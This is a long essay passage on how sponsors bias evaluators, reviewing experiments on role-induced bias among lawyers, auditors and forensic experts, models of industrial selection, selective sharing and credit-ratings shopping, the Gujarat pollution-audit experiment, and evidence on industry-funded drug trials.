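In one of the best-known experiments of this kind, published in 1993, George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues gave 80 undergraduates and 80 law students the same file from a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. They randomly assigned each student to the plaintiff's or the defendant's side. Before negotiating in pairs, each student guessed how much a judge had awarded and named a fair settlement. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that plaintiffs guessed an award $14,527 higher than defendants did and named a fair settlement $17,709 higher. The judge had awarded $30,560. Pairs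 whose views differed more took longer to settle and were more likely to reach no settlement.

Stubbornness might explain that last result, since stubborn people may both overrate their case and bargain badly. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, addressed this possibility by varying when students learned which side they were on. Some learned it before reading the case file, while others learned it only after they had read the file, guessed the award and named a fair settlement. Everyone then negotiated for up to 30 minutes, with legal fees mounting every five minutes. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, reports that the students who knew their side while reading disagreed more about the award and about fairness, settled less often and took longer when they did settle.

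The smaller disagreement in the second group is almost guaranteed, because those students had no side when they answered. The bargaining is more informative, because by then both groups had the same facts and the same money at stake, so negotiators who were simply calculating should have bargained equally hard. Autor's (2006) lecture slides, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, give the hypothesis behind the design, which is that people find it easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who knows who her client is before she opens the file has less protection against bias than one who finds out after forming her judgement.

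Later work with the same case makes lying an even less likely explanation. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) asked half of 98 business students to write down the weaknesses in their own case before guessing the award. The gap between the two sides' guesses was $21,783 without the list and $4,676 with it. A student who knew the likely award and was hiding it would have had no reason to change her guess after writing a list. Babcock and her co-authors had also tried telling people about the bias, but this made no difference. People expected their opponents to show it and thought they themselves were immune.

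The bias also appears very quickly. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, had 391 law students argue or judge a real insider-trading case in a mock Supreme Court. In most semesters, students learned their role at most about 40 minutes before predicting who would win. More than half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued for the defendant. The students who played judges fell in between. Reminding some students that they were now giving their opinion as a "neutral, sober observer" had no detectable effect.

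### Paying for an honest valuation

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, then tested working auditors. They recruited 139 from one of the four largest US accounting firms and used the answers of 130, because the other nine asked to be left out. Each auditor read five short cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle, and judged whether the company's accounting complied with those rules. Half read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor considering buying into the company.

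Auditors working for the company approved 29 per cent of the treatments, and those working for the investor approved 21 per cent. Each auditor judged five cases, so the gap amounts to two extra approvals for every five auditors. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.037) but modest, at a little under 0.4 of a standard deviation. When the auditors named the right accounting figures themselves, those working for the company again favoured it, though the paper reports that this difference was not significant. The printed test statistic and p-value for that comparison don't match, so one of them is presumably a misprint. Whether auditors gave their own figures before or after judging the company's made no significant difference, which is weak evidence against the idea that the bias comes from approving someone else's numbers.

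Nobody paid these auditors for accuracy, so their answers don't show whether they reflected sincere belief or loyalty to an imaginary client. To separate the two, the researchers put 112 members of the public into groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone had the same information about a company for sale. The agents first openly advised their buyer or seller. Then each agent wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the $14 million valuation set by eight professors of accounting and finance.

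Even in private, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Asked how far their role had biased them, on a scale from 0 to 10, they gave an average of 4.6. But they badly underestimated the size of the bias. Together, the two sides thought their roles accounted for about $1 million of difference, when the actual gap was nearly $8 million. So "without noticing" is slightly too strong, because the agents noticed some bias but corrected for only a fraction of it.

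The researchers also varied the agents' pay. Some got a flat $9, some shared in their principal's result, and some could earn future business from the principal. Pay affected what agents said openly. Only 17 per cent of those hoping for future business endorsed their principal's valuation unchanged, against about half of the others, and two-thirds of the changes they proposed made it more extreme. Pay made no significant difference to agents' private valuations, and those on a flat fee also leaned towards their own side. In a further experiment with another 112 people, the researchers paid every agent a flat fee and varied how well agents knew their principals. The gap in private valuations was again large, at about $5 million, and a few minutes of friendly conversation did not significantly widen it.

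This result counts against the idea of a calculating evaluator, who would have taken the $3. It also counts slightly against moral seduction, the theory that stronger interests and closer ties produce more bias. But each experiment had only 56 agents across six conditions, about nine in each, so either factor could have had a substantial effect that went undetected. Still, being on a side was enough by itself to bias the agents' judgement. A sponsor's money may affect an evaluator's private beliefs mainly by putting her on the sponsor's side. If so, an unpaid evaluator who thinks of herself as part of the team would be biased in the same way.

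### Two sides, the same offenders

Unlike a buyer's agent, who is supposed to be partisan, an expert witness is supposed to tell the court the truth, whoever hired her. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score offenders on two standard risk-assessment instruments, using the same case files. The researchers led some to believe that they were consulting for the prosecution and others for the defence.

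Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give the same offenders higher risk scores than experts who thought they were working for the defence. Psychologists call this adversarial allegiance. Earlier comparisons of real court cases in Texas had found that opposing experts often gave the same man very different scores, but lawyers choose their witnesses, so that could have been a selection effect. In the experiment, the researchers chose which side each expert worked for, which should have spread the experts' own leanings evenly across both sides.

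The experiment comes close to the counterfactual test for pliancy, but each expert worked for only one side, so it can detect bias only in the group and not in any one person. Many of the experts may not have leaned at all. A gap between two groups also doesn't show which of them was wrong. As Spamann points out about his own students, when two sides disagree systematically about one question, at least one must be biased, and possibly only one.

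### Amateurs, small sums and false stories

Most of the people in these experiments were students or passers-by with a few dollars at stake, whereas professionals have training and a reputation to protect. The evidence on professionals is thinner, but it suggests that their judgement shifts too. Among the auditors, neither age nor years of experience made any difference. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked practising lawyers to predict the outcomes of their own cases, and the predictions tended to favour their own sides. The study has the usual weakness of field evidence, since lawyers have some choice about which cases to take. Listing weaknesses, which had worked well on business students, did not help the lawyers. The researchers suggested that people who have invested more in a real case may be harder to persuade.

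The small sums matter less than they seem to. In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glockner (2014) cast students as prosecution or defence in a simulated criminal case and, according to Stark and Milyavsky, offered them €100 for correctly predicting the ruling. The bias persisted despite this incentive. Engel and Glockner also describe an unpublished study by Simon, Stenstrom and Read in which people investigated a cheating case on behalf of either a university or the accused student. The assigned role biased their judgement even though the researchers had told them to be objective. This study is especially relevant because an investigator is much closer to an evaluator than an advocate is.

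Several of the experiments relied on false stories. The forensic experts had no real client, and Stark and Milyavsky say that the Texas "judge" was an expert in civil litigation who put a value on the file. This is a problem for the results if participants see through the deception. A suspicious expert would presumably take extra care to look neutral, which would hide bias rather than create it. The auditors had unusually good reason to be suspicious, because their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. They rejected nearly three-quarters of the treatments, but the company's auditors were still more lenient than the others. Students, on the other hand, may guess what an experimenter hopes to find and act accordingly. Keeping answers private and rewarding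 accuracy reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

The basic finding has held up in studies by other researchers. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, reran the experiment on the order of events, and Spamann cites their study as a replication. Stark and Milyavsky gave the motorcycle case to 468 students at twelve US law schools, who this time acted as lawyers for the two sides, and found the bias again. It was stronger in students who scored high on a measure of dislike for ambiguity.

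The cause is less settled. Moral seduction is one of several explanations in which people believe what they want to believe. Spamann prefers the neutral term "role-induced bias", because the bias persists after people have left the role and no longer have a reason to want their side to win. In the rival explanation, people building a case adjust their reading of each piece of evidence until everything fits together, and they can't easily undo this afterwards. The agents' valuations fit both explanations about equally well. The cause matters little to someone relying on the certificate, but it affects what might help. Removing the reward should work if the cause is wishful thinking, but if the cause is building the case, an evaluator who has spent a month helping a client justify its figures will favour them however she is paid.

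No experiment described here followed an evaluator for four years. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues cite several studies in which the quality of auditors' decisions fell as their relationship with a client lengthened. A slow accumulation of concessions could explain this, but so could familiarity, or clients keeping the auditors they find easy. In the laboratory, the bias appeared within an hour. An evaluator may therefore be biased from the first day, and the idea that small concessions then increase the bias is still largely conjecture.

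Critics were not persuaded that this justified rebuilding an industry. In the same journal, the accounting researcher Mark Nelson called for more data before any reform. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was the greater risk. Nelson had a point about the evidence, since the 2006 theory paper itself concedes that the evidence was only indirect on whether the power to hire and fire auditors made audits worse.

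The modest size of the auditors' bias is not very reassuring either. Random errors cancel out when many evaluators judge many cases, as they did when the boiler engineer averaged her readings, but a bias towards the client remains because nearly every evaluator has a client who wants to pass.

### Room for judgement

The forensic experts used two instruments that leave very different amounts of discretion. The expert scores each of the twenty items on the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised as 0, 1 or 2, and many of the items concern character, such as superficial charm or lack of remorse. The Static-99R, which estimates the risk that a sexual offender will reoffend, has ten items, most of which a careful clerk could fill in from the record, such as the man's age on release, the number of earlier sexual offences, and whether any victim was a stranger.

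On the checklist, the gap between the two sides reached about 0.85 of a standard deviation. On the Static-99R, the largest gap was about half that. If the scores experts give an offender follow a bell curve, and the cut-off for "high risk" lies midway between the two sides' averages, a gap of 0.85 means that about 66 per cent of prosecution experts and 34 per cent of defence experts would rate him high risk. With a gap of 0.4, the figures would be about 58 and 42 per cent.

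An expert judging remorse from a file can favour one side considerably without writing anything false, but she has little room to do so when recording a date of birth. The comparison between the instruments is only suggestive, because they also differ in length and subject, and nobody varied discretion while holding the rest constant. The motorcycle case provides some independent support for the idea that discretion leaves room for bias. Stark and Milyavsky asked half of their students to list the weaknesses in their client's case, and the exercise reduced the bias in their predictions of the award but not in their views of a fair settlement. A prediction can be proved wrong, whereas a view about fairness can't, at least not to the person who holds it.

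Discretion also separates moral seduction from plain dishonesty. If the standard told the boiler engineer which fuel to use, how many tests to run and what to do about the margin of error, a reading of 97 would leave her nothing to interpret, and she could please the manufacturer only by knowingly breaking a rule. A calculating person might still do so, as the PricewaterhouseCoopers partners did, but an honest engineer could no longer favour the manufacturer without noticing.

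Even on the Static-99R, which is scored mechanically, the experts' scores differed depending on which side had hired them. Case files contain gaps and contradictions, and the expert has to resolve them to produce a score. Mechanical scoring can also miss important information, because a man's Static-99R score stays the same even if he has just announced that he will attack someone. An expert who wants to take the threat into account must use her own judgement, which can also favour the side that hired her.

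## How can a sponsor get the result it wants without changing anyone's mind?

A manufacturer that wants its boiler passed can hire an engineer who has always been lenient. The engineer doesn't change her mind, but buyers hear from a different mix of engineers. Selection effects like this can mislead a whole field of research even if everyone in it is honest.

### Funding the right method

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe an example involving drugs for irregular heartbeats (arrhythmias). Cardiologists in the late 1970s linked most heart attacks to arrhythmias and hoped that suppressing them would save lives, but they disagreed about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed suppressing arrhythmias, warned in 1979 that the drugs could make them worse, and his group judged the drugs by how many patients died. Joel Morganroth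 and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic and checked whether the drugs made the heartbeat more regular. That took days or weeks, whereas a study of deaths took years and cost far more.

Drug companies funded researchers like Morganroth and arranged for him to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should judge such drugs, while researchers with other views sat in the audience. The funded researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and joined FDA advisory panels, and researchers without industry money gradually adopted their measure too. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs sharply raised patients' risk of dying. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

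Morganroth recommended much the same methods before and after he began working with industry. Winkle also took industry money, but the companies cancelled his contracts after he found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously. Holman and Bruner conclude that industry changed who had influence without corrupting anyone. They call this industrial selection. The historical record can't quite prove their conclusion, because the money might have kept Morganroth from changing his mind the way Winkle did, so they simulated a field in which funding has no effect on how researchers think.

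In their simulation, twenty researchers choose in each round between giving the drug, which succeeds 45 per cent of the time, and giving no treatment, which succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Each researcher tries the option she currently thinks better, then updates her beliefs on her own and her colleagues' results using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence.

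In Holman and Bruner's model, researchers differ in productivity and in method. Each starts by running 50 to 100 trials a round, and her method determines what she counts as a success. Each therefore has her own success rates for the two options, scattered in a bell curve around the true ones, so some researchers honestly use methods that overstate the drug's success rate. In each round there is a 2 per cent chance that one researcher leaves. Her replacement copies the methods of someone already in the field, and is more likely to copy a productive researcher. A company pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method puts the drug's success rate more than a set margin above the true rate (3 percentage points in one set of runs).

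The company's money gives colleagues more favourable data to learn from, and it lets the funded researchers train more of the next generation. If four of the twenty researchers use flattering methods and everyone runs 75 trials a round, those four train about a fifth of all newcomers. If the company pays each of the four to run another 100 trials a round, their share rises to about 37 per cent.

In the simulations, even modest funding made the field significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and larger sums made it less likely still. Funding did not have this effect when everyone used the same method, because the company then had nobody to favour.

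Public money can make the problem worse. Holman and Bruner added to their model a public agency that supported any researcher who ran more than 75 trials a round. About half of researchers reached that level unaided, but about 90 per cent did with 20 extra trials from the company, so industry-funded researchers tended to receive public support as well. The field became significantly more accurate when the agency ignored industry-funded trials when choosing whom to support.

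Researchers in the simulation never improve their methods, whereas real cardiologists eventually ran a trial that counted deaths, and some of its leaders were industry-funded researchers. The simulation therefore probably overstates how lasting the damage is. It shows that selection would have been enough to cause the disaster, but it doesn't show how much of the real disaster came from selection.

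### Sharing other people's results

A sponsor can also leave the research alone and choose which results to publicise. In 1954 the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, set up by US cigarette makers, sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. In it, the committee emphasised research that suited the industry and questioned the rest. When the research comes from independent scientists, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) call this "selective sharing" in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*.

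A sponsor can do this because small studies often give the wrong result by chance. Suppose one treatment succeeds 55 per cent of the time and its rival 50 per cent. About 26 per cent of ten-patient studies of the better treatment will record fewer than five successes, which makes it look worse than its rival. If twenty scientists run one such study each, they will produce about five genuine but misleading results. With 1,000 patients per study, fewer than one study in a thousand would be misleading.

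Weatherall and colleagues simulated a community of scientists and policymakers who did no research. Each policymaker heard from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passed on every result that favoured the worse of two options and nothing else. In many runs, the policymakers became almost certain that the worse option was better, even though the scientists became almost certain of the truth.

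The policymakers initially give the truth a 25 per cent chance on average. In each round, the scientists' evidence multiplies a policymaker's confidence in the truth by a factor that is above 1 on average, and the propagandist's evidence multiplies it by a factor below 1. If the product of these factors is below 1, a long scientific debate moves her further from the truth. Large studies help her, as does hearing from more scientists. A larger scientific community often doesn't help. If she still listens to the same few scientists, the extra ones mainly supply the propagandist with more misleading results.

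Sponsors can run their own studies and publish only the favourable ones, which Weatherall and colleagues call biased production. A sponsor that can afford 1,000 trials of the better treatment does best to run them as 1,000 separate studies and publish the 450 or so failures. A single large study would almost certainly favour the better treatment, leaving the sponsor with nothing to publish. But when many scientists are working on a hard problem, selective sharing is often more effective, costs less and attracts less suspicion. Selective sharing may not need a sponsor. In another version of the simulation, a journalist who always reported one study from each side slowed the policymakers' progress towards the truth.

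These policymakers treat the propagandist's studies as if nobody had selected them. They can even count the same study twice, if it reaches them from both the scientist and the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues found that removing the double counting reduced the propagandist's influence but left the general pattern in place. They didn't simulate policymakers who allow for the selection, though they suggest that someone should. A reader who knew that a sponsor passed on only favorable results would learn little from each one, so the findings apply best to readers who don't know that the sponsor chose what they see.

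A sponsor can combine selective sharing with industrial selection by funding researchers whose work suits it and then publicising what they find. This works even when the research is sound. The tobacco committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, a researcher at the US National Cancer Institute who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. Cigarette makers could use his work to blame lung cancer on asbestos instead of smoking.

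### Trying several laboratories

A manufacturer seeking a certificate needs only one favourable result, and the buyer may never learn about the unfavourable ones. Suppose an unsafe boiler has a 20 per cent chance of passing at any one laboratory, and the laboratories make their mistakes independently. If the manufacturer can try *n* laboratories, its chance of getting at least one pass is 1 minus 0.8 to the power *n*, which is 20 per cent for one laboratory, 49 per cent for three and 67 per cent for five. Trying more laboratories raises the chance of a pass without making any of them less honest or accurate.

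The certificate also becomes less informative. Suppose that half of all boilers are unsafe and that a safe boiler has a 90 per cent chance of passing at each laboratory. If manufacturers get one try, about 82 per cent of certified boilers are safe. With five tries, the figure falls to about 60 per cent, not much better than the 50 per cent a buyer could expect without a certificate.

Laboratories that use the same instruments and methods will often make the same mistakes. If they always reached the same verdict, the manufacturer's chance of a pass would stay at 20 per cent however many laboratories it tried. If they shared a verdict half the time and judged independently otherwise, the chance would be about 34 per cent with three laboratories and 44 per cent with five. Buyers are worst off if each of five laboratories misses a different fifth of unsafe boilers, because a manufacturer that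 tries all five will then always get a pass.

Differences between evaluators help whoever sees all the verdicts, so buyers shouldn't necessarily want laboratories to be alike. A buyer who required passes from all five would accept only about one in 3,000 unsafe boilers if the laboratories were independent, but one in five if they always agreed.

Companies that issue bonds can shop for credit ratings in this way, because they can get a private indication of a rating before deciding whether to pay for its publication. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) quotes a president of the rating agency Moody's, who acknowledged that there was a lot of shopping and that the market didn't know which agencies had looked at a deal without getting the job.

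Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, assume that every agency is honest and right on average. Published ratings can still be too high, because issuers choose which rating to publish, and the highest of several unbiased estimates is biased upwards. If the agencies' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the higher of two ratings is on average about 0.56 of a standard deviation above the truth, and the highest of five about 1.16. Issuers gain little by shopping for ratings of simple assets, because agencies nearly agree about them. Agencies disagree more about complex assets, and Skreta and Veldkamp argue that ratings became inflated as these assets became more common. They also find that adding more agencies would worsen the inflation, because issuers would have more ratings to choose from.

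Investors who understood this could treat a missing rating as bad news, and issuers would then have to publish every rating they got. Skreta and Veldkamp assume investors don't do this. They reason that investors had learned to trust ratings when most assets were simple, and would need a long run of disappointing results before they noticed the change.

### The price of a good name

Rating agencies have long answered such worries by pointing to their need to protect their reputations. According to Bolton and colleagues, Standard & Poor's told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2002 that the value of its ratings business depended wholly on the market's continued confidence in its ratings. An evaluator that passes unsafe products risks exposure, and clients won't pay for a certificate that nobody believes, so it should give up one client rather than risk losing all of them. Cole and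 Cooley defend a version of this argument in *Rating Agencies*. In their model, reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments, although they accept that some distortion will always remain because buyers need not reveal the ratings they receive.

Whether the argument works depends on how much the evaluator stands to gain and lose. Suppose a laboratory will keep a client only if it passes an unsafe boiler. Call the yearly profit from that client *F*, and the discount factor *d*, meaning that a pound due in a year's time is worth *d* pounds today. Keeping the client is then worth *F* + *dF* + *d*²*F* and so on, which adds up to *F*/(1 − *d*). If *p* is the chance that someone exposes the false pass and *L* is the laboratory's loss if that happens, the laboratory gains by passing the boiler when

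*F*/(1 − *d*) > *pL*.

Suppose the client brings in £100,000 a year and *d* is 0.9, so keeping the client is worth £1 million. With a 10 per cent chance of exposure and a £5 million loss if exposed, the laboratory's expected loss is £500,000, so it gains by passing the boiler. If the loss were £20 million, the expected loss would be £2 million, and the laboratory would do better to fail the boiler.

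If the harm takes ten years to come to light, the laboratory again gains by passing the boiler. A loss of £20 million in ten years is equivalent to only about £7 million today, so a 10 per cent chance of it has an expected cost of about £700,000. Reputation is therefore a poor safeguard against slow harms, such as those from leaded petrol.

Much of what a laboratory can lose is its business with other clients. Suppose it has *N* equally profitable clients and would lose all of them if exposed. Then *L* is *N* times the value of one client, *F*/(1 − *d*). That value cancels out, and passing the boiler pays if 1/*N* is greater than *p*. With a 10 per cent chance of exposure, a laboratory with five clients gains by passing the boiler, and a laboratory with twenty gains by failing it. But if three of the twenty clients want the same favour, and a single investigation would expose all three passes,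 refusing costs the laboratory 15 per cent of its business for certain. Agreeing costs it 10 per cent on average, since it has a 10 per cent chance of losing everything.

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, reach a similar conclusion with a fuller model of rating agencies. Reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When those products become a major source of income, the agency always has some chance of being too lax, and it is certain to inflate its ratings once its reputation is good enough. An agency may therefore spend years earning trust with accurate ratings and then exploit that trust by inflating them. This is a problem for the reputation argument, which implies that buyers are safest with the most reputable evaluators.

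In Bolton and colleagues' model, a rating agency earns its fee only if the issuer publishes the rating, and no issuer wants to publish a bad one. The agency calls every investment good if its fee exceeds the accuracy of its information times the chance that a bad investment defaults times the value of its future business. If its information is 80 per cent accurate and a quarter of bad investments default, it will inflate ratings for any fee above a fifth of the value of its future business.

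Agencies can charge more for a good rating when more investors take ratings at face value. Bolton and colleagues expect this to happen in booms, when defaults are also rarer and inflated ratings are less likely to be exposed, so they predict that ratings will be most inflated then. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, also argue that the value of a reputation rises and falls with the economy, partly because agencies compete for good analysts. In a revised version of their paper, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) found that an agency is also more likely to inflate ratings for issuers that bring it repeated or large business. They also found that, over a broad range of conditions, two competing agencies serve the market worse than one, because issuers can shop between them.

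Their model favours the reputation argument in one way, because it assumes that investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied. A real evaluator can claim she made an honest mistake, which lowers *p*. She may even believe it, and an evaluator whose judgement has shifted in her client's favour won't weigh *F* against *L* at all.

Credit ratings are unusually well studied, but the same incentive can arise wherever someone earns money from other people's trust. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025), in *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard*, modelled online marketplaces that rate their own sellers. They found that a marketplace has an incentive to inflate the ratings because it takes a commission on every sale.

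### Strict laboratories lose clients

So far the laboratories have stayed the same size, but a laboratory that loses clients will shrink. Suppose strict laboratories wrongly pass 10 per cent of unsafe boilers and lenient ones 30 per cent, and each group starts with half of the manufacturers whose boilers are unsafe. A manufacturer that passes returns to the same laboratory the next year. One that fails chooses again, and is more likely to pick a laboratory that already has many clients. The strict laboratories' share of these manufacturers falls from 50 per cent to 45 per cent after one year, 26 per cent after five years and 11 per cent after ten. Over the ten years, the rate of wrong passes rises from 20 per cent to nearly 28 per cent, although no laboratory has changed its standards.

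In practice, some strict laboratories would become more lenient. A strict laboratory that is losing clients can see that leniency would bring in business, and each client that leaves gives it less business to protect by staying strict. Baghai and Becker, in *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, found that Standard & Poor's eased its standards relative to other agencies after a procedural mistake shut it out of much of one market, and that it then won back part of the business. The lenient evaluators in a market may therefore include both some who were always lenient and some who became lenient to survive.

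A regulator may end up listening mainly to lenient evaluators too. If it wants advice from engineers who have tested a lot of boilers, most of them will be at the busiest laboratories, which by then are mostly lenient. The regulator would then resemble the public agency in Holman and Bruner's simulation, which backed productive researchers regardless of why they were productive.

A manufacturer with a safe boiler, however, has less to fear from a strict laboratory, and might pay extra for its certificate if buyers valued it more. Buyers would first have to know which laboratories are strict. They could learn this from accidents, if accidents were common and someone traced each one to the laboratory that passed the boiler. They could also learn it from the laboratories' records of boilers they rejected, but manufacturers have a strong incentive to keep those private.

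## How much do findings change when the interested party pays?

To measure how a sponsor's money affects a finding, researchers need either the true answer or a second answer to the same question from an evaluator paid by someone else. Both are hard to get outside a laboratory. A team of economists measured the effect in the Indian state of Gujarat, where engineers repeated auditors' pollution readings and a lottery decided which factories could keep choosing their own auditors.

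### Pollution readings in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Gujarat High Court has required highly polluting factories (mostly textile plants in the study) to have a yearly environmental audit. Under the client-pays model, the factory picks and pays a certified audit firm. The auditors are supposed to visit three times a year, sample the waste water and the boiler's chimney gases, and send the results to the factory and the state regulator. On paper the rules are strict. Audit teams must renew their certificates every two years, no firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file inaccurate reports.

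*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that audits paid for by the factories produced unreliable information. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the work cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

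To learn the true levels, the researchers had engineers from independent colleges make unannounced back-checks soon after the audits, measuring the same pollutants at the same points. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories were within the limit, with 73 per cent between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent over the limit.

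Readings could bunch under a limit innocently if owners spent just enough on filters to comply, or if a friendly regulator set the limit at a level most factories could just meet. In either case, the engineers' readings would have bunched there too.

Advance notice, another innocent explanation, can't account for most of the gap. Auditors made appointments and the engineers didn't, so some factories may have run their filters properly or eased off their boilers on the day of the audit. Even an honest auditor would then have recorded less pollution than the engineers did later. But auditors also made appointments at the factories in the reformed system, and there they reported far more violations.

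Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. Much of this was presumably fraud, with auditors making up readings rather than misjudging them. The engineers also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported, which is odd if the auditors only wanted to please their clients. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low one. The 29 per cent therefore reflects laziness and cost-cutting as well as favouritism, so it is poor evidence of how much payment biases a careful auditor's judgement.

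### What happened when factories lost the choice

The researchers had randomly assigned 233 of the study's 473 factories to a different system. They picked each factory's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. The auditors knew that engineers would repeat a fifth of their readings. In the second year, their pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

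False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, from roughly 29 per cent of readings to 5 per cent. But auditors under the new system still put 39 per cent of particle readings in the band just below the limit, where the engineers found 14 per cent.

To test whether the new system had simply attracted more honest firms, Duflo and colleagues compared reports by the same firm under both systems. They could do this because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both at once in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a reformed factory than at an ordinary one. A stricter version of this comparison, which subtracts the engineers' readings from the auditors', found a difference in the same direction but is less certain (p = 0.12), because the researchers had back-checks from both groups only near the end.

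The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visit, average pollution at the reformed factories was 0.21 of a standard deviation lower than at the others, mainly because of cleaner waste water. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the improvement came from the dirtiest factories. These had the most to fear from an accurate report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The size of the improvement depends on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the improvement fell to 0.11 of a standard deviation.

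The experiment can't show which part of the reform produced the effect. The researchers introduced random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee and the back-checks together because they had too few factories to test each one separately. They also doubted that some parts would work alone. An auditor could take the higher fee and still not measure anything. If factories still chose their auditors, an auditor who wanted to be hired again would benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. And an auditor assigned at random couldn't afford to do the work without a decent fee.

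Accuracy pay is a partial exception, since it started a year later. When it began, reported pollution at the reformed factories jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the trend, which suggests that the pay helped. But nobody randomised the timing, so the estimate assumes that nothing else changed for those factories at the turn of the year. A regulator who can afford only one of the measures would have to guess which to choose.

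The researchers estimate that the full package cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking.

### Do drug companies just test better drugs?

Medical researchers can't recheck how well a drug worked the way an engineer can resample a chimney, so they have mostly compared company-funded trials with trials funded by others. The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. It covers 75 papers on studies of drugs and medical devices.

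Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independent studies favoured a product, about 64 per cent of company-funded ones would report favourable results and 67 per cent would reach favourable conclusions. The conclusions of company-funded studies also matched their results less often. The review had only four papers on side effects, too few to draw a useful conclusion.

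Poor methods don't explain the difference. Company-funded studies did about as well as other studies on randomisation and on keeping track of patients, and they were better at concealing who received which treatment. Cochrane concluded that the usual checklists for judging a trial's quality don't capture whatever causes the bias.

Defenders of drug companies can reasonably argue that company trials should succeed more often than university trials, because companies drop most candidate drugs early and pay for large trials only of those they believe in. The higher success rate would then come from the choice of drugs to test rather than from the sponsor's influence on the results.

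Comparisons between companies weaken this reply. AAFP's *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, a summary for family doctors of an earlier version of the Cochrane review, reports that a trial was 5.9 times as likely to favour the drug under test when its maker paid as when the maker of the rival drug paid. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 12.5, and the two groups of trials may still have tested different drugs.

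Trial design can also help the sponsor without any misreporting. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers test only whether a new drug is worse than an old one by no more than an agreed margin. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* found that 55 of 57 company-funded non-inferiority trials, or similar "equivalence" trials, gave the sponsor the result it wanted. A company with a decent drug and a generous margin should nearly always pass, so the high success rate doesn't by itself show misreporting.

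### The same two drugs under different sponsors

To meet the objection about better drugs, a researcher has to hold the drugs constant. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, was able to do this for antidepressants and antipsychotics because different parties had often funded trials of the same pair of drugs. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Eli Lilly's Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in one trial out of three with other funding.

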